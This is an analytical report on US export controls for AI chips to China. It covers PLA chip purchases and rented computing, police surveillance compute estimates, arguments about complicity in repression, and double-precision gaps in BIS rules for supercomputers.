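The PLA can rent computing time on chips it does not own. WireScreen found that the Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the rest of the PLA, had awarded a 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) contract for GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing power. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the military sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

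If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the $2.8 million Paratera contract would buy 1.4 million hours, equivalent to about 160 chips running continuously for a year. That is half the computing time DeepSeek needed for the full training of V3, though DeepSeek used H800s and the contract may cover slower chips.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, describes a similar request from July 2024, in which a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. If these are ordinary processor cores, the request equals about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps one to two dozen modern servers. It isn't clear how much GPU time the unit also wanted.

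In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that at least seven universities that support the armed forces were seeking access to H200s. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both among the Seven Sons, wanted to rent them. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had succeeded, and found no evidence that anyone had broken US export rules.

The assurances in BIS's H200 rule are harder to rely on when the Chinese buyer rents out computing time, because the buyer screens its own customers and a university's cybersecurity school can plausibly describe almost any work as research. A contract for computing time is evidence that someone intended to pay for it, but any account of what the PLA ran on the machines is mostly guesswork.

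### Using a model that someone else trained

McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit asked for a system that used a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Because DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, McFaul and Bresnick see a direct link between American computing power and Chinese military capability.

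The requests and DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips are well documented. McFaul and Bresnick have to infer that the PLA put the models into service and that it would have had to use something worse without American chips. The second inference has some support. The Wire China cites research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024. But this is evidence of what Chinese companies preferred when they had a choice, and McFaul and Bresnick note that at least one of them, Zhipu, now reportedly trains on Huawei's chips.

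In one of their examples, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 H100s to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a small model from Alibaba for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Llama, a model released openly by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further. If so, the PLA wanted to run a largely American model, and no limit on China's chips would have stopped Meta from making it.

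*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters report (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), also says that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions. An actual vehicle is better evidence than a request, but the Communist Party officials promoting it had every reason to make it sound impressive. The same Reuters review found a PLA tender from November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied the dogs, according to the version in the Taipei Times (2025).

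### What the PLA wants the systems to do

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the widest survey of military uses. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several purposes.

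Many of the requests concern command. The PLA wants systems that gather news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political crises, and others that help officers plan operations. Probasco and colleagues think these systems may appeal to the PLA especially because it does not trust its officers' judgement. One targeting request is for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location. The researchers also noticed that the PLA is particularly interested in finding American ships and submarines.

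The PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. McFaul and Bresnick found a later request for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles.

Some of the cyber requests are specific. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought four servers with A100s that had to run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a training system that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". These are fairly convincing military uses, but not all of them need the best chips. Hashcat, for example, also runs well on gaming cards.

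The evidence is weakest for logistics, which BIS cited in 2022. A few requests for planning systems mention allocating resources. The Joint Logistics Support Force also rented GPU time, but WireScreen does not say in its announcement what the time was for.

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests they studied do not include classified ones, so the most important projects may be missing. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting and expects many projects to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they have no information on whether the PLA adopted what it paid for or how well any of it performs. Because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, the researchers withheld references to individual requests, which makes their work hard for outsiders to check.

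The hawks can fairly say that the PLA wants AI for nearly everything an army does. To show that AI has made the PLA much more dangerous, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as from exercises, captured equipment or intelligence reports, and they would need still more to show that American chips were responsible.

### Whether the PLA would depend on American chips

Jensen Huang, whom McFaul and Bresnick quote, responds that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. This is a sensible argument, since an army that builds its systems on a rival's chips has to worry about hidden access and losing its supply in a crisis. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* notes that in 2025 a Chinese regulator opened an investigation into a suspected back door in the H20. Nvidia also said that military use would be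 a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance.

Some evidence supports Huang. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA requests require domestic technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes 100 Trust, a Chinese supplier with defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. The company advertises domestic components and builds mainly on Huawei's chips. Moolenaar has cited the Jamestown Foundation on the PLA's use of DeepSeek, but on this point its findings support Nvidia. In 2020 CSET could not find any orders for high-end Chinese AI chips, so the PLA evidently has more alternatives now than it did then.

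Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that Chinese companies already make all the chips the Chinese military could use, "with millions to spare". The newspaper cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei will make millions of chips in 2026. But Chinese companies are waiting to buy those chips, so they are not really spare, though the PLA could probably get them first.

The hawks reply that the PLA must want American chips because it keeps asking for them. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Even a requirement for domestic technology doesn't always rule out American chips. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon, so that the purchase looks domestic.

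The tenders show that the PLA is willing to use American chips, but not that it needs them. A research unit might ask for an A100 because its programmers know Nvidia's software or because it wants to compare the chip with Huawei's, and The New York Times raises the possibility that some units wanted to take the chips apart. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics told Bloomberg that adapting a Chinese model for military use would be significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. It seems that without direct purchases of American chips, the PLA could often do the same work, but more slowly.

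### How few chips the PLA has ordered

Nvidia's Rizzo also said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that WireScreen's numbers fall far short of that. Nvidia told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The known orders are small next to commercial ones. NDTV reports that a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu province sought 384 H200s for a data centre. That is several times as many chips as C4ADS found in half a year across all the universities and institutes it covered.

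| Buyer | Chips | What the source documents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA units, 2025 | At least 8 H20s | Requests | Neowin |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, July 2025 | 8 A100s | Purchase | Tom's Hardware |
| Beihang University, March 2026 | 4 A100s | Purchase | Tom's Hardware |
| Universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips | Procurement contracts | C4ADS |
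| National University of Defense Technology | Unknown number in 474 servers | Contract award | WireScreen |
| County-owned company in Jiangsu | 384 H200s | Request | NDTV |
| All buyers of smuggled chips in China, 2024 | About 140,000 | Estimate | The Wire China |

The big exception is the National University of Defense Technology, which awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. WireScreen does not give the number of AI chips, but at eight per server, which is common for large AI machines, the cluster would have 3,792. "A few dozen" is therefore probably far too low.

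Even so, the total is unlikely to be large by commercial standards. If each of WireScreen's 540 records was for a full eight-chip server, they would add up to 4,320 chips, or about 8,100 with the university's cluster. The Wire China cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. If the US government had stopped nine out of ten, 14,000 would still have got through, which is more than the PLA's documented orders over seven years, even on these generous assumptions. BIS's new rule also allows for legal sales of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, by Khawam's figures.

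Classified purchases and rented computing would raise the PLA's share by an unknown amount. The estimate of smuggled chips is also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also quotes a Chinese start-up founder who thought in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. That figure is roughly consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it.

Export controls can hinder the PLA even when some chips get through. Costello told The New York Times that the restrictions slowed the military down and made it compromise on what it bought, and that it took about a year to adapt. A small military unit with a fixed budget may also lose out to a technology company when trying to buy smuggled chips. But delaying some purchases by months falls far short of keeping the chips away from the PLA.

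Rizzo's comparison with 100,000-chip systems is also misleading because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In its requests for eight H20s, the PLA sought a machine that could run the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory in total, 96 on each chip, so the model fits on one server with a little room for the user's data. Deng similarly says that a single eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

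If Deng is right, the small size of the orders is not very reassuring, and controls would have to be almost perfect to stop the PLA from running or adapting models on American chips. Even then, the PLA would have Huawei's chips.

Large numbers of chips matter mainly for training. Fully training DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, would have taken a single server with eight H800s about 40 years. Chip controls are therefore much more likely to slow the civilian companies that train models than to keep military units from using the models they download. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing these companies would hamper the PLA too, since they make China's most capable models. The effect depends on how much the PLA gains from having the newest model, and the laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 planned to use them on two fairly small models.

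## Chips and state surveillance in China

Hawks also want to keep AI chips away from China's police and censors. In June 2026 Moolenaar backed a bill requiring American cloud companies to check who rents their chips, and said China's AI build-up "fuels its military and surveillance ambitions", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). There is good evidence that Chinese police have used American chips and that some of their systems did terrible harm. It is less clear whether they needed powerful chips, the only ones BIS's thresholds cover.

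### What the computing is for

A developer first trains a recognition model on labelled images until it can identify faces, number plates or types of car. Apart from updates, the developer trains the model only once. Recognition models are far smaller than leading language models, so a few chips are usually enough to train one.

The police then run the model continuously on video from their cameras. This takes many more chips in total, but each chip can handle its own group of cameras without exchanging data with the others, so the police don't need the large, tightly linked clusters that companies use to train language models.

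Language models are a newer surveillance tool. They can translate messages, summarise a suspect's file or judge whether a post breaks the censorship rules. They can also describe what is happening in a video, which lets an officer search footage by typing a question. They are much bigger than recognition models and need more computing for each image.

### A city's cameras

Officials in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, use a "City Brain" for everything from waste disposal to public security. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites press reports from 2021 that the system was connected to at least 290,000 cameras.

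Nvidia has published a test of conventional video analysis on the T4, a small data-centre chip from 2018. One T4 processed 64 high-definition streams, finding and tracking the objects in each and sorting vehicles by type, colour and make. At that rate, Pudong would need about 4,500 T4s for 290,000 streams. The T4's TPP is 1,040, less than a quarter of BIS's main threshold of 4,800. A more demanding program would need more chips, unless the police checked fewer frames per second.

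Now suppose the police want a language model to watch the video and report, for example, whether a crowd is gathering. In Nvidia's tests of such a system, the model takes 80 frames from every ten seconds of video and reads them as 7,840 tokens, the small units into which language models divide their input. Assume that the model has 8 billion parameters, that each token takes two operations per parameter, and that an H200 reaches 40 percent of its top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Each camera then requires:

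2 × 8 billion × 7,840 ≈ 125 trillion operations every ten seconds

That is 12.5 trillion per second. An H200 running at 792 trillion can therefore handle about 63 cameras, almost the same number as the T4, despite having 15 times the TPP.

| Analysis of 290,000 cameras | Chip | Cameras per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detection and tracking | T4 | 64 | 4,500 |
| Language model, all footage | H200 | 63 | 4,600 |
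| Language model, all footage | H20 | 9 | 30,700 |
| Language model, 1 percent of footage | H200 | 63 | 46 |

These figures are rough because they leave out the work of turning video into tokens and assume that the model answers only yes or no. Nvidia's *RTVI-VLM Performance* notes that a chip can handle fewer cameras if the model must describe each clip. The Institute for Progress reported that the H20 is strong at inference, but that strength probably wouldn't help much with yes-or-no alerts. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates long answers, and here the model spends nearly all its time processing input.

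The last row of the table is the most realistic. Nvidia's *How to Run Vision Language Model Inference on Live Video Streams* (2026) advises developers to have a program that uses less computing power monitor the video continuously and send only relevant clips to the language model. If the program sent 1 percent of the video, Pudong would need six ordinary eight-chip servers.

Processing text takes even less computing power. On the same assumptions, a censor who used this model to read a billion 50-token messages a day would need about 12 H200s, or a few dozen to handle peak hours.

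### American chips in Xinjiang

The best-known case is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2020 The New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the centre since it opened in 2016, and that its computers could process more footage in a day than one person could watch in a year (reposted in Low 2020). This would not take many chips. Even a person who never slept could watch only 365 days of video in a year, and six Nvidia T4s could process that much in a day by handling 365 cameras at once.

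The centre had much more computing power than this. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, has an entry titled *Xinjiang SC Center* for what seems to be the same site. It lists one machine from 2018 with Nvidia's P100 chips and another from 2019 with V100s. The second machine's 44,720 processor cores are consistent with 130 servers with four V100s each, or 520 chips. The V100's TPP is about 2,000, so BIS's current thresholds would not cover it. Sugon built both machines. According to Technology Times, Nvidia said in 2020 that it had given Sugon no technical help since a US ban the year before.

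Recent purchases can involve even weaker chips. *Hardwired Repression*, a C4ADS report (Kondi 2026), describes a "smart campus" that a vocational school in Xinjiang ordered in October 2024 for about $113,000. The school belongs to a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. Fifteen Hikvision terminals recognise students' faces at the canteen and at building entrances, and the system sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The contract calls for ten desktop computers with Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti gaming cards. Elsewhere, the documents list a card from AMD, another American chip company, as an alternative.

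Kondi found this contract by searching records of about 420,000 projects in the region for mentions of data centres. She warns against drawing general conclusions from her case studies, but all the American technology she identified in the documents fell below the thresholds for banned chips.

Far more powerful chips may soon reach the region. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports Bloomberg's finding that Chinese companies hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. Bloomberg's analysis does not show that the data centres are for policing. If all the chips were H200s, they could run the language model in the example on more than 7 million cameras, so the companies probably have customers other than the police in mind.

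The system used to send many people to the camps in Xinjiang may have needed hardly any AI chips. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) is an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, government documents and interviews with more than 100 people. Kang reports that the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the main policing software in Xinjiang, combined police and other records and tagged people with labels such as "went on pilgrimage". Administrators then calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week in 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them.

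Adding up a score from a list of tags is ordinary database work. According to Kang, a former Chinese partner of IBM copied the software from an IBM product, and the police ran it with American databases and cloud software. IBM says it cut ties with the partner in 2014. This is strong evidence that American technology helped China repress people, but a limit on advanced AI chips would not have stopped it.

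### The 2019 listings

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried to control who gets American technology for surveillance. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese organisations that BIS said were implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. The regional police, 18 local police bureaus and a police college made up 20 of them. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that this appeared to be the first time BIS had used the list this way against companies accused of human rights abuses.

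The Entity List suits the surveillance problem better than a threshold for total processing performance does, because it requires a licence to sell a listed company any item subject to US export rules, including weak chips. BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore needs a licence to sell Hikvision a gaming card that it may sell to a Chinese student without one.

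The listing had an effect. Kang writes that the flow of American technology to China's surveillance system slowed considerably from 2019, and that Nvidia and Intel had worked with the three biggest Chinese surveillance companies until sanctions came in. But American chips kept appearing in Chinese surveillance projects. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a county government in southern China that bought a Hikvision system that ran on Nvidia hardware and included Uyghur detection as a standard feature. IPVM, a video surveillance research company, uncovered the contract. It also found at least eight police projects that required Nvidia and Intel chips for Uyghur detection, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*.

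There were also too many companies to list. Brookings (2020) counted more than 1,400 that sold recognition and tracking tools to Xinjiang's surveillance industry. It judged that listing a handful had not yet slowed those few significantly, but it was writing less than a year after the listing. iFlytek, one of the listed companies, seems to have done well since. Ryan and colleagues call it a major provider of language-model systems to China's police, courts and prisons.

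### Language models as monitors

Since early 2025, Chinese police have been keen to announce that they use language models, and Ryan and colleagues found many such announcements from local bureaus. One bureau in Gansu province said its DeepSeek-based system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments. Officials have reason to exaggerate in such announcements, and Ryan and colleagues say that generative AI is at a relatively early stage in city surveillance.

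They also found that the government is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages. Commercial models do not handle these languages well enough, and companies have little reason to improve models for such small markets. This is probably the clearest example of a new ability, because police could not previously find enough Uyghur speakers to read everyone's messages, and a model could do most of that reading.

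AI already does much of China's censorship, but people still make the difficult judgements. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) attributes this partly to a shortage of data. As a government punishes dissent more, people write less of it, which leaves censors with fewer examples for training their systems. People also invent puns and code words that are missing from a model's training data. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and may be looking for grounds for hope, but more chips would not solve the shortage of data.

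Some of the firmest evidence comes from people who tried to use American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a banned user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of people's travel. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports bans on accounts, probably from China, that had asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. These users needed only an internet connection, so chip controls would not have hindered them.

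### Whether limits on powerful chips reduce surveillance

The limits probably make little difference to ordinary camera analysis. By Nvidia's figures, an A100, which the rules cover, is 5.5 times as fast as a T4 at detecting people but only 2.2 times as fast at detecting faces. A police force that cannot get an A100 can buy between three and six T4s instead and use more space and electricity. Many Chinese-made chips can also do this work.

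Hawks can correctly reply that newer uses need more computing. In the Pudong example, the language model took 15 times as much computing as conventional analysis. According to Nvidia, its L40S chip processes 649 frames a second with a standard detector, but only 102 with one that looks for whatever an operator describes in words.

The reply is strongest when applied to the whole country. Kondi cites an estimate that China has 700 million face-recognition cameras. Running a language model on all their footage would take about 11 million H200s. BIS's new rule might let China buy about 900,000, enough to cover 8 percent of the cameras if the chips were used for nothing else. A chip shortage could therefore slow China's police if they wanted to expand continuous analysis from a few rich districts to nationwide coverage.

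But the police don't need to analyse all the footage. Analysing 1 percent of it nationwide would take about 110,000 H200s, fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024. The police can also afford to buy chips. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan, nearly $200 billion, on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget. If chips are scarce, commercial buyers will probably run short before the police do.

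### The complicity argument

Some people think American companies should not supply these systems even if the police would manage without them. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer means to stab someone should refuse to sell him a knife, even if the shop next door will. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues similarly in calling for tighter rules so that Western technology does not contribute to crimes against humanity.

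The complicity argument does not depend on a forecast about AI, so it applies as much to the hard drives and fingerprint readers American companies sold years ago as to the newest Nvidia chip. Some members of Congress have taken it up. After the 2025 investigation, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he wanted to question technology companies about how customers used their exports and expected that Congress would have to subpoena the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025).

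Complicity depends heavily on what the seller knew and how closely the product was tied to the abuse. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the American company Cisco, alleging that it had customised technology that the police used to find and torture them. Cisco denied involvement and told Kang that such claims could expose companies to lawsuits "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods". According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 on 23 June 2026 that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, the old law the plaintiffs relied on, and that a separate law on torture does not cover aiding and abetting. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cisco were true.

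Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, argues that the ruling frees American companies to help repressive governments. He had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, and he acknowledges that victims can still try suing in state and foreign courts. The Court's majority suggested that Congress and the president might provide a remedy, which gives people who accept the complicity argument more reason to want export controls.

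This argument gives hawks little reason to want controls based on TPP. Nvidia might be complicit in repression if it knowingly sells a gaming card for a school that tracks Uyghur students, but hardly if it sells an H200 to a company that runs a shopping chatbot. Hawks could answer that Nvidia often doesn't know where its chips end up, so it should not sell them to China at all. But Intel's processors and Seagate's hard drives are just as hard to trace, and the main chip bills would not stop their sale. C4ADS's recommendations fit the argument better. It wants the government to require checks on where sensitive technology goes after shipment to regions with documented atrocities, set clearer liability for exporters, and add China Telecom, which runs at least four data centres in Xinjiang, to the entity list.

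## Supercomputers, weapons design and the wrong kind of chip

BIS's 2022 argument about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles doesn't depend on AI being useful, because weapons designers mostly use supercomputers for physics. But physics and AI need different things from a chip, and BIS's thresholds measure what AI needs.

### Why weapons designers need so much computing

China's last declared nuclear test was in July 1996. Designers who cannot explode a warhead have to calculate whether an old one would still work, or what a change to the design would do. Their programs divide the warhead into a grid of small cells and work out how the pressure, temperature and density in each cell change from one tiny time step to the next. Smaller cells give more accurate results, but halving their width makes eight times as many of them and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of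 computation increases 16-fold.

Other weapons designers use similar programs. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Wind tunnels can usually reproduce those conditions only briefly, so designers simulate the hot, turbulent air around the missile. Submarine designers simulate water flowing past the hull and propeller to predict how much noise an enemy could hear.

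Many of these programs use double precision (FP64), which is arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. In the submarine example, the water pressure at a depth of 100 metres is about 1.1 million pascals. A 32-bit number of that size can change only in increments of an eighth of a pascal, so rounding would erase the noise of a quiet submarine, which can be fainter than that. A 64-bit number can change in increments of less than a billionth of a pascal. Programmers can avoid this problem by storing only the difference from the background pressure, but rounding errors also build up over millions of calculation steps, so double precision is safer. AI models can use much less precise arithmetic, sometimes with numbers of only 4 bits.

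In a 2021 statement carried by Converge Digest, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called supercomputing "vital for the development of many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons". "Almost all" seems too strong. American designers developed nearly all the warheads in today's US stockpile on computers far slower than one H200, though the designers could also check their calculations by exploding a warhead. Supercomputers matter most for new designs that China cannot test, and it doesn't need them to build more warheads of a design it already trusts.

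### The controls from 2015 to 2022

In 2015 the fastest supercomputer in the world was Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel processors. In February the Bureau of Industry and Security added the university and three national supercomputing centres to the entity list, stating in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that Tianhe-2 and an older machine were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It did not publish its evidence. In April Intel confirmed that the US government had refused it a licence to supply more chips for Tianhe-2.

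The 2015 listing was relatively mild. BIS required a licence for everything it controlled, but said it would review applications involving the four Chinese institutions case by case. In the same notice, it set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies it accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

BIS then extended the listings to companies that made supercomputers and their chips. In 2019 it added the server maker Sugon and several related organisations. The law firm Winston & Strawn quotes BIS as saying that Sugon, the defence university and a computing institute in Wuxi were leading China's work on exascale computers, which do at least a billion billion calculations a second. In April 2021 BIS added four more supercomputing centres and three chip organisations, including Phytium, a Tianjin designer whose processors had been linked to hypersonic weapons research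 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

Phytium's case showed that a ban on American chips could do little by itself. The company designed its own processors using American software, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. According to a news article reposted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), this trade was legal and hard to regulate, because the same chip could run a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer.

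The October 2022 rule tried to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement to many foreign-made products when they were going to 28 listed Chinese organisations, including Phytium and Sugon. It explained that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with American technology. It also required a licence for certain chips and computers whenever the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can do either of these within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large warehouse room:

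- 100 petaflops in double precision
- 200 petaflops in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers

BIS expected the end-use rule to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and computers. Most of the expected licensing burden therefore came from the controls based on a chip's AI performance.

### The nuclear weapons laboratory

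The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's nuclear weapons, and the United States put it on an export blacklist in 1997. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* summarises a Wall Street Journal review of the academy's procurement documents. The review found that the academy had obtained chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020. According to Straight Arrow News, many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

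The Journal also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven were about maintaining nuclear weapons. The papers are better evidence than most of the PLA tenders because the researchers described work they had already done. They don't show how much the chips improved any weapon.

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the committee's *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, he linked the report to an Air Force general's preparations for war with China within two years, and criticised the US government.

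McCaul had good reason to be angry that a 25-year-old ban had failed, but tighter limits on AI chips would probably not have prevented the failure. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* reports that the academy's papers describe computers with Intel Xeon Gold processors, which are common in servers, and Nvidia GeForce RTX gaming cards. Most of the gaming cards on sale at the time fall below BIS's main AI threshold. They also run double-precision calculations at only a thirty-second or a sixty-fourth of their single-precision speed, so the Xeons may have done much of the work on demanding physics calculations.

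### Measuring the wrong thing

TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a double-precision operation counts eight times as much as an 8-bit one. But chipmakers have increased low-precision speeds so much that double precision almost never determines a chip's score. The H200's best double-precision speed is 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 67 × 64 = 4,288, while its 8-bit speed gives 15,832. A chip that matched the H200's double-precision speed and did nothing else would fall below the main threshold of 4,800, though BIS's second tier might cover it.

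The table gives two double-precision speeds. The matrix speed applies only when a chip multiplies large blocks of numbers on special circuits called tensor cores, and the ordinary speed applies to everything else. Nvidia publishes figures for boards of eight B200s or B300s, so the table shows one-eighth of each figure. The H200's speeds come from Nvidia's page for that chip, and the H20's from the reseller's listing in Tom's Hardware.

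| Chip | Ordinary FP64 (trillion per second) | Matrix FP64 (trillion per second) | Grid example (trillion per second) | TPP | BIS policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | Not listed | 1 | 2,368 | Below the AI thresholds |
| H200 | 34 | 67 | 2.4 | 15,832 | Case by case |
| B200 | 37 | 37 | 4 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

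The H200 is 27 times as fast as the B300, the newest chip in the table, at ordinary double-precision arithmetic and 54 times as fast at double-precision matrix multiplication, although the H200's TPP is less than a third of the B300's. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls the B300's double-precision performance "dramatically lower" than the B200's. Nvidia seems to have cut double-precision performance to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic, which suits AI. Even the V100 from 2017, which falls below BIS's thresholds, performs about 7.8 trillion double-precision operations per second, six times as many as the B300.

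The H200 and B200 are more closely matched. The H200 is faster at matrix multiplication but slightly slower at ordinary double precision. Many simulations also spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The "grid example" column assumes a program that does one operation for every two bytes it reads. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can do at most 2.4 trillion operations per second. The B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second and reaches 4 trillion. The B300 reads as fast as the B200, but its circuits can only do 1.25 trillion.

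So the supercomputing argument supports keeping the B200 from China, but gives much less support to barring the B300. It is also a reason to worry about the H200, since BIS decided in January 2026 to consider license applications for it case by case. Until then the mismatch hardly mattered, because BIS's AI threshold happened to cover Nvidia's best chips for physics, and most Chinese applications for them faced a presumption of denial.

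The Bureau of Industry and Security named AMD's MI325X alongside the H200 as a chip that qualifies for case-by-case review. AMD rates it at 81.7 trillion operations per second for ordinary double precision and 163.4 trillion for matrix operations, more than twice the H200's speed. The chip shares its basic design with those in El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons.

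### Would the supercomputer rule catch these chips?

The separate rule on supercomputers does count double precision. About 2,900 H200s reach 100 petaflops at their ordinary double-precision speed. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent have each received roughly 10,000. Either company could reach about 340 petaflops by linking all of these chips, although both almost certainly want them for AI.

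However, the rule seems to have a gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lists the chips to which the supercomputer provision applies, including the category for weaker chips such as the H20 but not the main category for AI chips above the thresholds. BIS presumably saw no need to include the main category, because those chips already required a licence that it would usually refuse. The January 2026 rule changed the policy of usually refusing those licences but did not add the chips to the list.

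On a plain reading, an exporter who knows that an H20 is going into a Chinese supercomputer faces a presumption of denial, while an exporter of the H200, which is far more suitable for supercomputers, can get case-by-case review. BIS could still refuse the H200 licence, and the exporter must certify that the sale breaks no other rule on end users or end uses.

The H20 is the only recent case in which the government is known to have relied on the supercomputer argument. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials had imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress had made a similar argument, calculating that about 2,700 H20s would reach 200 petaflops in single precision and fit comfortably within the volume limit. Chinese companies had ordered around 1.3 million H20s, so they would have had to split them among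 almost 500 clusters to keep each one below 200 petaflops.

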